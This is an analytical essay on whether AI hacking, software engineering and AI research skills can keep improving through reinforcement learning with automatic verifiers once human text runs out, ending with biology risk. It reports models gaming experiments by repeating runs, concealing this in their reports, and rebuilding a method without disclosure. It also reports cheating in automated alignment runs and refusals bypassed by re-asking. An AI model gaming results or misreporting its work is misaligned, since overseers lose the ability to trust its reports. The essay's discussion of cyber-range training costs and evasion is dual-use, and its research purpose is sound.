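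On both accounts, models could keep getting better at hacking after human text runs out. If Millidge is right, companies mainly need a base model that sometimes succeeds and software for it to attack. If Anthropic is right, a shortage of text would slow progress in hacking only by slowing progress in coding, reasoning and autonomy, all of which developers already improve with verifiers. A shortage would matter most if the gains in hacking came from better pretraining. Millidge thinks Mythos Preview was probably also much larger than earlier models, but he expects size alone to bring broad, modest gains.

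The two accounts differ more on what a cautious company could do. If hacking skill comes from direct training, a company can make its model less dangerous by leaving attacks out of the training. If the skill is a by-product of learning to program, any company that improves its model's programming also improves its hacking.

A developer could settle much of this by training two copies of one base model on the same coding tasks and adding attack environments for only one. If the copy without them learned to hack nearly as well, the by-product account would be right. Repeating the experiment with an older base model would show how much pretraining contributed. Anthropic could also publish a list of the environments it used, which would cost less than the experiment.

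Without such evidence, outsiders can look at which skills improved, but this may not distinguish direct training from ordinary coding practice. Both should help most with the stages of an attack that are easy to check. Coding practice teaches a model a lot about faulty programs but almost nothing about hiding from a security team.

### GPT-6 Astra on real software

Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, worked with OpenAI to measure both kinds of skill. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The main test, FrontierCyber, uses current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Testers give the model a goal, which they can verify it has reached, and the model has to find its own way in.

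| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all 226 challenges | 34 solved | 86 solved |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| Attacks with many stages | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: attacks on simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
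| Short tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |

Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database, a common browser's engine and an up-to-date mobile device, and Irregular is reporting them to the makers. A major protection was switched off in the browser test, so an attacker would need another flaw to take over a normal browser.

The difficulty labels deserve little weight, because Irregular assigned them by predicting how hard each challenge would be, and both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. The evasion result is more interesting because it barely changed while nearly all the others improved. Evasion is also the hardest stage to practise against a verifier. This fits the idea that models improve fastest where a program can mark their work, although results from a single pair of models can't establish it.

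### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range, called Zero Energy, working with the security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI did not plant a route through it for models to find, as it had in earlier ranges, and followed many of the practices that security experts recommend.

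The models began on a computer connected to the network, without any of the company's passwords. AISI told them only to obtain one secret belonging to an administrator of the research systems. As in a capture-the-flag exercise, checking for success only required comparing a model's answer with the real secret.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the results on 1 December. The run counts, times and costs below come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

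| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The model succeeded in all 12 runs, though one with a true success rate of 78% would do the same about one time in twenty. The difference from GPT-5.6 Sol is still too large to be luck. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said that the institute had expected the range to last much longer.

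The models also formed hypotheses about how the protected services behaved, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models work this way in its earlier ranges. It said the results supported OpenAI's view that both models had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking. The NCSC said in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that such progress changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

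Some of the conditions helped the models. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists several that AISI itself pointed out:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results do not apply to the versions the public can use.
- The range had automatic protection on its computers, but no person or AI system responded to the attack.
- One important Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.
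- The network was small, had no real users and did not use cloud services, which most organisations now rely on.
- A mistake in the network's set-up let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer computers.

The last item matters a great deal because it removed an obstacle that AISI had meant the models to overcome. But AISI also thought the models could have done better with a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide.

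Astra succeeded on AISI's hardened network, but Irregular found that the same model could not defeat fully hardened targets. The two organisations probably meant different things by "hardened". A company can follow good practice throughout its network and still run a product with an undiscovered flaw, whereas Irregular's Elite challenges require a model to defeat the best-protected products themselves.

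Zero Energy would already be nearly useless for training GPT-6.2 Astra, because the model solved it every time. Developers would need harder ranges, and this one took experts five months to build.

Running the attempts is relatively cheap, even though GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt used 73.1 million tokens. If a model with a starting success rate of one in 1,000 needed 35,000 attempts to learn a comparable attack, a rough figure taken from the puzzle-game experiments, it would use about 2.6 trillion tokens. At $168 per attempt, that would cost about $5.9 million, which a leading company could easily afford.

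### Defenders, alarms and live targets

A model attacking a copy of a server can crash it 20 times and succeed on the twenty-first try, but the first crash of a real server may lead the owner to investigate and repair the flaw. Many cyber ranges reward the model for reaching the goal no matter how easy its activity is to detect, so training on them would probably produce attackers that are easy to detect.

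A developer could end each attempt at the first alarm, but the model would then succeed less often and learn more slowly. Suppose a model reaches its goal in 30% of attempts and sets off no alarms in a tenth of those successes. Training needs groups of attempts that contain both a success and a failure. With groups of eight, 94% would contain both if alarms were ignored, but only 22% would if an alarm counted as a failure. Training would slow but not stop, provided the alarms in the simulation resemble real ones.

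Human defenders are a more serious obstacle. They notice odd behaviour that no alarm is set to detect, and they change their methods after an attack. Developers could train an attacker against AI defenders instead, but it might learn to exploit those defenders' particular blind spots rather than learn to hide in general.

The same method can train defenders. After a model repairs a flaw, a program can check that the old exploit no longer works and that the software still passes its tests. In a Microsoft test, models read reports about attackers and write rules for detecting them in a computer's activity records, and a program scores how well the rules work. A company could also train attacking and defending models against each other, so that the task gets harder for both as they improve, much as it did for AlphaZero when it played against itself.

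Defenders have already benefited. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), Richard Horne, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand in one month.

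A software repair protects nobody until people install it. Verifiers can help train a model to write good repairs, but they can't shorten the time an organisation takes to approve them. A hospital may have to check that an update won't disable its equipment, while an attacker whose exploit fails can usually try another target. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. He thought autonomous defences were too immature to rely on, and expected attacks to grow in the meantime.

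### How quickly other developers catch up

If good environments are the scarce input, as Millidge argues, other developers can match Mythos Preview without vast computing power or a base model of the same size. He expected open models to reach a similar level within about a year, by spring 2027.

Some of the necessary material is already public. Cheng and colleagues released the smart-contract test and the software for running it. An automatically scored test can also serve as a training environment, so researchers who publish one to measure the danger may make the skill easier to train.

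AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that in July 2026 the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, performed like leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

The best open model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, from June 2026. It matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, on short tasks, but on the ranges it did only as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it struggled to carry out long plans. AISI also treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them.

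Millidge's account predicts a narrowing gap, but other explanations are possible. Open developers may have trained their models on closed models' answers, which would bring them close to the leaders without their own attack environments. They have also had more computing power each year. AISI's comparison doesn't distinguish between these causes.

If the lag of four to seven months held, open models would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. AISI warned against assuming that it would, because its measurement did not show whether open developers could reproduce a jump as large as the one in April. In July, AISI and its American counterpart tested another open model, Kimi K3, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models. Cheng and colleagues predicted in May that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available in 6 to 12 months, or between November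 2026 and May 2027.

Open models are also cheap. A long attempt at one of AISI's cyber ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model got less far. DeepSeek can't monitor people who run the model on their own computers, or withdraw their access if they misuse it. The model sometimes refused AISI's tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

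### The attacks of autumn 2026

For several months after Mythos Preview appeared, real attacks did not increase in proportion to the number of flaws being found. In early November, officials still had not seen exploitation rise to match the surge in repairs. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

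The attackers were combining software made for security testing with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. One such tool was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that criminals and state-backed groups were using it.

These attacks were much less sophisticated than the laboratory results. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The AI tools worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. They were also noisy and so easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that future tools might do more to avoid detection.

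The autumn attacks are therefore weak evidence about the limits of the best models, or about whether those models got their skill from reinforcement learning. They do show that an attacker can cause harm without matching Zero Energy's results. A forgotten password or an unprotected service might once have gone unnoticed for years, but a cheap model can find it in minutes. Stopping pretraining tomorrow would not remove that ability, because the models that have it are already on people's own computers.

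## Software engineering and AI research

Programmers write tests as part of their ordinary work, so software has more ready-made verifiers than almost any other subject. AI research consists largely of writing and running programs, so a model that gets better at programming may also speed up the research used to build its successors. That research might also find ways to train models on much less human text, which would delay the point at which developers run out of it.

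### Long projects that are easy to check

METR measures time horizons at a 50% success rate on its own set of tasks, which are mostly in software, whereas AISI uses an 80% success rate for hacking. By METR's measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about one hour in early 2025, and the leading models' horizons doubled roughly every 3.5 months that year.

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued that models do far better on software projects that are easy and cheap to check and need no new ideas. He estimated that time horizons on these projects are around 20 times longer than on METR's tasks, and thought well over 100 times was plausible. He had previously expected about four times. At 20 times, a model with a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks would complete half of such projects that take a person 240 hours, or six working weeks.

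Greenblatt directly estimated that the models of March 2026 had a time horizon of between a month and several years at a 50% success rate, if a model could spend about as much as a person would cost. He expected the horizon at a 90% success rate to still be hours or days at the end of the year.

In his view, a verifier helps during training and also afterward, when the model can use it to catch its own mistakes. If a model makes a serious mistake on 2% of its steps, and every such mistake ruins the project, it will finish half of the projects that take 34 steps. If tests catch 95% of those mistakes in time to repair them, only one step in 1,000 does lasting damage, and the model will finish half of the projects that take 693 steps, about 20 times as many.

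Greenblatt thinks performance falls most sharply when a model can't check its own work, even if its developer can still check it during training. He thinks the further drop is much smaller when the developer can't easily check it either. If he is right, much of the models' strength in software comes from being able to use a verifier while they work, which takes computing power but no further human text.

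He tried this on two projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years of work. He spent an hour or two writing instructions, and a program he had written managed the agents. On each project the agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. One result matched or nearly matched a large commercial program in some respects but had bugs and missing features and fell short in others. The other was impressive but mostly worse than the best free program of its kind. The code was poor in both, and he had to remind the agents to clean it up and to keep going.

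Greenblatt finds models especially good at writing replacements for existing programs, where they can check their work against the original. He also cites a C compiler (a program that translates C code into processor instructions) that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself.

### Passing the tests and passing review

Maintainers may still reject code that passes its tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares test results with human judgement. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes for tasks in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's 500-task subset of SWE-bench. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

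The reviewers also assessed 47 changes written by people, which the projects had previously accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore treated 68% as a perfect score, so a model with 34% approval would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the reviewers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the reviewers than with the tests.

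Some rejected changes were only untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or failed to fix the reported problem, so the tests had missed real faults. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that tests can also reject solutions that work, because programmers often write a test to confirm one particular change.

The comparison somewhat disadvantages the models because they had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and try again. METR also expects that better instructions would fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Reviewers' approval seemed to rise about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only the leading models.

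An earlier METR study suggests that rejected work can still save time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of its attempts at 18 real tasks, but none of the 15 changes that METR inspected was ready to use. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, and METR estimated that these needed an average of 26 minutes of repairs. People had taken an average of 1.3 hours to do the tasks.

Untidy code probably matters less in an attack than in research. An attacker may use an exploit once and throw it away, while a company's researchers have to understand and build on one another's code for years. Training a model only to pass tests could therefore improve hacking more than it speeds up research.

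### What a program can check in AI research

AI research includes several kinds of work, and the cost of checking it varies enormously.

| Part of the work | How to check it | Cost of one check | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast low-level code | Compare its output with a slower version's, and time it | Almost nothing | Seconds or minutes |
| Infrastructure | Run tests, including simulated failures and heavy use | Low, unless the test needs many machines | Minutes to hours |
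| Small experiments | Train a small model and measure its loss or test score | A few dollars to thousands | Minutes to days |
| Large training runs | Measure the same things at full size | Millions of times the computing of a small run | Weeks or months |
| Choosing ideas | Wait for the results of the research that follows | The cost of that research | Weeks to years |

Greenblatt counts only some of this work as both easy and cheap to check. For example, a model can build an internal tool from a precise description, or write a faster version of an experiment and confirm on a small example that the results match. But speeding up a full training run often changes the results slightly, and checking whether the change does harm takes another expensive run. He is unsure whether building reinforcement learning environments qualifies, because it is hard to tell whether an environment is any good.

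AI has already produced some results better than people's in software engineering and AI research, the first row of the table. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes a system that wrote code for one of the calculations in AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. The code ran over 15% faster than the best human version.

Small experiments can also work well. Andrej Karpathy let an agent modify a program that trains a small language model. In about two days it tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, none of which Karpathy had found himself. Together, these changes cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by about 11%.

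People have still done most of the work in a similar public contest to train a GPT-2-level model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, entrants have cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records. AI systems are listed as helping with only four recent improvements.

Vals AI's *RSI Index* includes a task with an unusually strict verifier. A model has 24 hours and one processor to build a program that compresses a body of text, and the program must restore every byte. The score is the size of the compressed text plus the size of everything needed to unpack it, so a model can't improve its score by hiding the text in the unpacking program. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 1.2505 bits per byte for $443. A specialised human-built compressor did slightly better, at 1.2435.

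### Rewarding predicted results

When an experiment takes hours instead of minutes, reinforcement learning becomes very expensive. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, wanted to train a model to suggest better ways of training language models. The natural reward is the gain from a suggestion:

gain = loss with the standard training recipe − loss with the suggested change

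This is a sound verifier, but each use requires training a model. In the paper's example, training a 486-million-parameter model on 8 billion tokens takes about 45 hours on a single processor. If each of 100 training steps used 32 research situations, with 8 suggestions for each, the verifier would have to score 25,600 suggestions, which would take about 1.15 million processor-hours and cost over $16 million.

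Their method, LM2LM, rewards predicted gains instead. The researchers ran 100 real experiments and gave the results to OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, then made new suggestions, GPT-6 Sol predicted how much each would help, and the smaller model learned from those predictions.

The smaller model might learn to make suggestions that GPT-6 Sol overrates. The researchers therefore paused training three times, ran real experiments on some of the highest-rated suggestions, and added the results to the records GPT-6 Sol could read. They ran 200 real experiments in all.

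The table shows the average gains for ordinary language models on tasks that the researchers held back from training. They measured the gains by running the experiments, and report them in thousandths of a bit per byte of text. A negative number means that the suggestions made the results worse.

| Model making the suggestions | Average gain | Suggestions that made things worse |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B before training | −7.9 | 70% |
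| Qwen3.8-27B with 300 past results to read | 4.0 | 41% |
| GPT-6 Sol with 300 past results to read | 6.2 | 30% |
| Qwen3.8-27B after LM2LM | 17.1 | 39% |

The trained model's average gain was almost three times GPT-6 Sol's, but when Lin and colleagues compared the two situation by situation, the trained model won only 52% of the time. Its higher average came from a few large gains, and it made more harmful suggestions than GPT-6 Sol.

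The real experiments were essential. Without the three corrections, the predictor's accuracy at ranking pairs of suggestions fell from 72% to 37% after 128 steps. That is worse than chance, so further training would have taught the model to prefer worse ideas. With the corrections, and a fourth late in the longer run, the predictor's accuracy was still 61%.

One mistake shows how this happened. The predictor predicted that a certain change to NanoChat, one of the models in the experiment, would help, but it did harm. The share of NanoChat suggestions that included this change rose from 30% to 79% without corrections and fell to 8% with them.

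Real experiments cost about $200 each on average, so running all the roughly 24,600 suggestions made in training would have cost about $4.9 million. LM2LM cost $56,100. A company could therefore use reinforcement learning in a subject where it can afford to check fewer than one attempt in a hundred. It would still need a predictor that starts out better than chance, and GPT-6 Sol's judgement presumably comes partly from research papers that people wrote.

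### Whole research projects

These experiments each test a small change to something that already works. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether models could make a larger discovery by giving them a problem that people had recently solved. Researchers had developed SDPO, a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 the same goal as the SDPO researchers, along with a strong existing method to improve on and 3,000 processor-hours each. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

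Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, but made training much slower. With equal training time, the part of the method that counted achieved 15% and seemed to copy methods Sol already had. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all.

Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, and their records show that they knew this would mislead. Sol left the repeats out of its report, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. Researchers would have to check everything such a model reported, which would take up some of the time the model saves.

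Newer models that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper still fell short of its results. GPT-6 Astra came closest, by partly rebuilding SDPO without disclosing it. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and stopped after several experiments failed. Owen and Bye conclude that models have trouble both finding ideas and carrying them out.

This was a single problem with a numerical score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on two research questions that had no such score. The questions came from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One asked how to control the personality a language model adopts, and the other how to detect when new data no longer resembles the data a model learned from. For each question, the agent, which was based on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for model use, and a separate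 budget for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work.

Both agents did the engineering without help, apart from one bug in the supporting software. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed problems that most people surveyed beforehand had expected them not to solve. But the graders gave their papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents began with ideas much like those of the original researchers, then abandoned them after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Each finished with more than half of its model budget unspent. AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out serious flaws, but the agents added caveats instead of starting again. One human grader called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand".

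Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. Still, two questions are a small sample, and the graders had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers.

Models have done much better where they could make many attempts that each took little computing. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception and giving way to a user's mistaken beliefs. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each method they proposed took about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and a program then ran several tests of the behaviour and combined the scores.

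For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing an idea. They submitted ideas for seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

However, the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result is the best of about 150 scored methods. Picking the highest of so many noisy scores overstates how good the method is. If luck typically shifted the scores of 150 equally good methods by 2 points, the top score would be about 5 points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also used a test that the agents never saw. The top method improved on the untrained model there for all ten kinds of behaviour,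 so the gains were not all luck.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. One common trick was to resubmit the same method in the hope of scoring higher by chance, much as Sol and Fable 5 had done. According to the paper, nobody has tested whether the improvements would persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

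The number of attempts probably explains much of the difference between these results. An agent that can test a method in half an hour has time to try many ideas that fail. In the SDPO problem, there was a score, but the whole search had to fit within 3,000 processor-hours. In the NeurIPS projects, the agents had no reliable way to tell whether they were getting closer.

### Can models choose good experiments?

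A researcher with good taste needs fewer experiments because more of them are worth running. Greenblatt saw his agents' poor taste as the main obstacle when he tried to automate safety research. The agents could finish simple projects that would take a person between a day and a few weeks, often making up for bad choices by being more thorough. On a problem in AI research that people had already worked hard to optimise, they made only between a few days and a little over a week of progress. They mostly tried small adjustments and struggled to find good ideas.

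Six months later, *TasteVal* (2026) reported much better results on one part of research taste. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models a fixed problem and measured how well they chose experiments and interpreted the results. The tested model could only describe experiments, and a separate model, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code and ran them, so differences in coding skill had little effect on the score.

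The test has eight problems, with a limit of 40 processor-hours for each attempt. At least two human experts worked on each one under the same limits, with the same coding model, and the best human attempt set the standard. The score is a compute multiplier:

multiplier = computing the expert needed / computing the model needed

The multiplier is the time the expert took to reach a certain score divided by the time the model took to reach it. That score is the lower of their two final scores. If the expert took 40 hours to reach it and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'.

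Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that the leading models' multiplier has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of the models' final results, regardless of speed, has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of a speed-up. Models may be getting much faster at reaching good answers without their answers improving at the same pace. Each further improvement in the score may also be harder to find than the last.

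The researchers chose problems with quick feedback and clear scores, so the results are little evidence of how well models can choose a research question or judge work that has no score. Evidence on that kind of judgement is less favourable to the models. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers.

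Agreement with experts is a weaker standard than a real result, since experts could be wrong about which proposal would succeed. But it is often the only standard available before someone does the research.

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, which includes planning research projects and designing graphics. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored an average of 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In a later test of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

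### What the companies report

AI companies describe more automation than most of these tests suggest. OpenAI said in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had done much of the post-training of a smaller model, Luna, saving OpenAI's researchers several weeks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol did this from a fairly vague instruction. Kirgis and colleagues point out that Sol's role doesn't appear in OpenAI's 81-page document on the models' safety and abilities.

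Anthropic said in June that Claude could handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, and that people made fewer than 10% of the decisions about direction. That figure is hard to interpret because decisions differ so much in importance, and a person who makes one decision in twenty may still have chosen the whole project.

The reports and the tests may both be accurate. Training a smaller model with established methods gives plenty of feedback and needs few new ideas, so it resembles the work that models do well. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much progress at the leading companies depends on open-ended research rather than on improving clear scores. If most of it comes from improving scores, the models' failure on the researchers' two questions would do little to slow the companies.

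### Could faster research remove the data wall?

The feedback argument begins with work that programs can check. Models write faster code and run more experiments, so researchers develop better training methods sooner. Some of those methods let a model learn more from each page, which makes the shortage of human text less severe. The better models then speed up research again.

Research on learning from less text can be verified automatically. A program can train two small models on the same text with different methods and compare their losses on text that neither has seen. The LM2LM experiments already come close to this, because they fix the size of the training run and reward a lower loss.

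The amount of computing needed to use up all the text grows with the square of the effective supply. A method that made each token as useful as three would therefore leave room for nine times as much computing, if training on those tokens took as much computing as training on three times the text. Nesov estimates that the largest training systems are growing 3.55-fold a year, and at that rate the method would delay the point at which the text runs out by about 21 months. He expects growth to slow to 1.4-fold a year once spending levels off, and the delay would then be six and a half years.

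A single discovery of that size would only delay the shortage. To keep ahead of growth in computing indefinitely, methods would have to get about 1.9 times as much out of the same text each year as the year before at the faster rate, or about 1.2 times as much at the slower one. The second target seems much more achievable, and the first would apply only while companies could keep increasing their spending so quickly.

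In a small example of AI research that saved data in later training, Chen and colleagues had agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to behave better. With about 2,400 training examples, the early version came close to the finished model's scores on the ten kinds of behaviour. Published recipes for open models use a hundred to a thousand times as many examples, but they also cover many other things. The work didn't reduce the amount of text needed in pretraining.

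Models could also help by building environments for other models to practise in. In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Greenblatt estimated that having a model practise on one difficult programming task might cost between $10 and $1,000, so spending a similar amount on building the task could be worthwhile. That money would go further if models did the building. He accepted that this could make progress accelerate, but expected the effect to grow gradually, since models would help people build environments long before they could build them without people.

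The first serious bottleneck is computing power. Suppose 40% of the time in a research project goes on writing code and 60% on waiting for experiments. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project becomes only 1.6 times faster. Even instant coding would make it just 1.7 times faster, because the experiments would take as long as before.

Better taste could ease this bottleneck by reducing the number of experiments needed. If Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.3 applied to the whole project, waiting would fall from 60% of the original time to 26%. With coding ten times faster as well, the project would be 3.3 times faster. However, the multiplier was measured on eight small problems and may not apply to a company's largest experiments, which take the longest.

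Small experiments can also mislead. A method that reduces the text a small model needs may do nothing for a large one, and only a large run can show whether it works at that scale. A training run of 10²⁶ operations uses about four million times as much computing as the 486-million-parameter example from LM2LM. It would be impractical for models to practise on runs of that size, because a single group of eight attempts would require eight full training runs. Like human researchers, models would have to learn from small experiments without being sure that the lessons apply to large runs.

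Greenblatt thinks that a model able to use expensive experiments more efficiently than the best people would speed up AI research enormously and might automate it completely. In spring 2026, he expected such a model to take at least several years. TasteVal suggests that models have since reached this level of efficiency on small problems with quick feedback, sooner than his estimate would suggest, but the SDPO and NeurIPS projects show how much can go wrong on longer problems.

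Research might speed up a lot before models reach that level. Greenblatt believes that much progress comes from fairly uninteresting work, so models that engineer very quickly but have mediocre research taste could still make a large difference while people supplied the ideas. This is partly why he raised his estimate of the chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%.

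Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into an existing forecasting model, assuming that the recent three-month doubling continues and applies to research at the leading companies. The estimated chance that improving taste could by itself set off runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. The median date for AI far beyond human ability moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. The new figures depend on less than a year of rapid improvement, measured on problems the researchers chose because they were easy to check.

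## Dangerous abilities that have no cheap verifier

An AI researcher who picks a poor experiment usually finds out within weeks. For several other abilities that feature in accounts of catastrophe, feedback comes more slowly or only once. Whether a biological or chemical weapon works depends on what happens in the physical world, persuasion depends on how people react, and a plan to win political power may take years to succeed or fail. The table compares these abilities with hacking and AI research. Most abilities have two rows, because a computer can check some of the work in nearly every subject.

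| Ability | What could check an attempt | Cost of one attempt | Delay | Can a developer reset it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | A program that looks for the flag or the forbidden power | About a dollar to a few hundred | Minutes to two days | Yes |
| AI research: small experiments | The loss or test score of a small model | A few dollars to thousands | Minutes to days | Yes |
| AI research: choosing a direction | The research that follows | The cost of that research | Weeks to years | Rarely |
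| Biology and chemistry: predicting known results | Stored laboratory measurements | Computing only | Minutes | Yes, until the stored results run out |
| Biology and chemistry: making something that works | A physical test | Staff, materials and equipment | Days to months | Partly, with fresh samples |
| Persuasion in one conversation | Surveys before and after | A few dollars per participant | Minutes | No, because the person remembers |
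| Lasting changes in belief or behaviour | Following the same people over time | Much more per participant | Weeks to years | No |
| Long-run strategy | The final outcome | The cost of the whole campaign or business | Months to years | No |

Nobody can return a person or an electorate to an earlier state, and this is a bigger obstacle than cost. GRPO compares several attempts from the same starting point, which a developer can't do without such a reset. Cost alone doesn't explain which rows are hard, because a survey participant costs less than a run on a difficult cyber range.

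### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic sets two thresholds for biological and chemical danger. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make known weapons. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if a well-funded team developing new weapons could use it in place of one of the few specialists in the world whom the project would otherwise need.

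People have already written about known weapons, and models are very good at combining published knowledge. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that models first outscored biology PhDs on its open-ended questions in early 2024 and later beat their score by as much as 60%. In another experiment, people without a scientific background wrote instructions for a virology procedure. Those who used a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible version as those who had only the internet. If 10% of the internet-only group had succeeded, for example, about 34% of the group with the model would have.

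A data wall would not take this help away, because the relevant text is already in the training data. Developers could remove some of it. AISI mentions early evidence that excluding certain harmful sources from training can prevent a model from learning dangerous skills without losing harmless ones, though nobody yet knows how precise or effective this would be. Filtering would probably be less effective against hacking, because a model might rediscover through practice what the filter had removed.

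Written instructions alone are not enough to make a weapon, because laboratory work also relies on tacit skill, which people learn by doing. Anthropic counts this skill among the factors it finds hard to measure. AISI's internal studies suggest that models can make up for some of it. Novices with access to a model completed hard laboratory tasks, and those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed, although this may be because more diligent people asked more questions.

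### A year of little change in biology

The evidence on new weapons comes mostly from experts who try to plan a catastrophe with a model's help and then rate how useful it was. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview used a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time and 4 means it offers the rare insights of a world-leading specialist. The median rating was 2, and nobody gave a 4. The experts valued the model's command of the literature but found it overconfident, inclined to overcomplicate plans, and poor at telling valuable ideas from implausible ones.

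Five months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reported similar results. The biology experts' median rating was again 2, and those who had also tested the previous model, Mythos 5, rated the new one the same or lower. Testers complained that it kept settling on the same design however they phrased the request. It also guessed some quantities, and users without the expertise to challenge them carried the errors forward. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports no improvement on several of these weaknesses.

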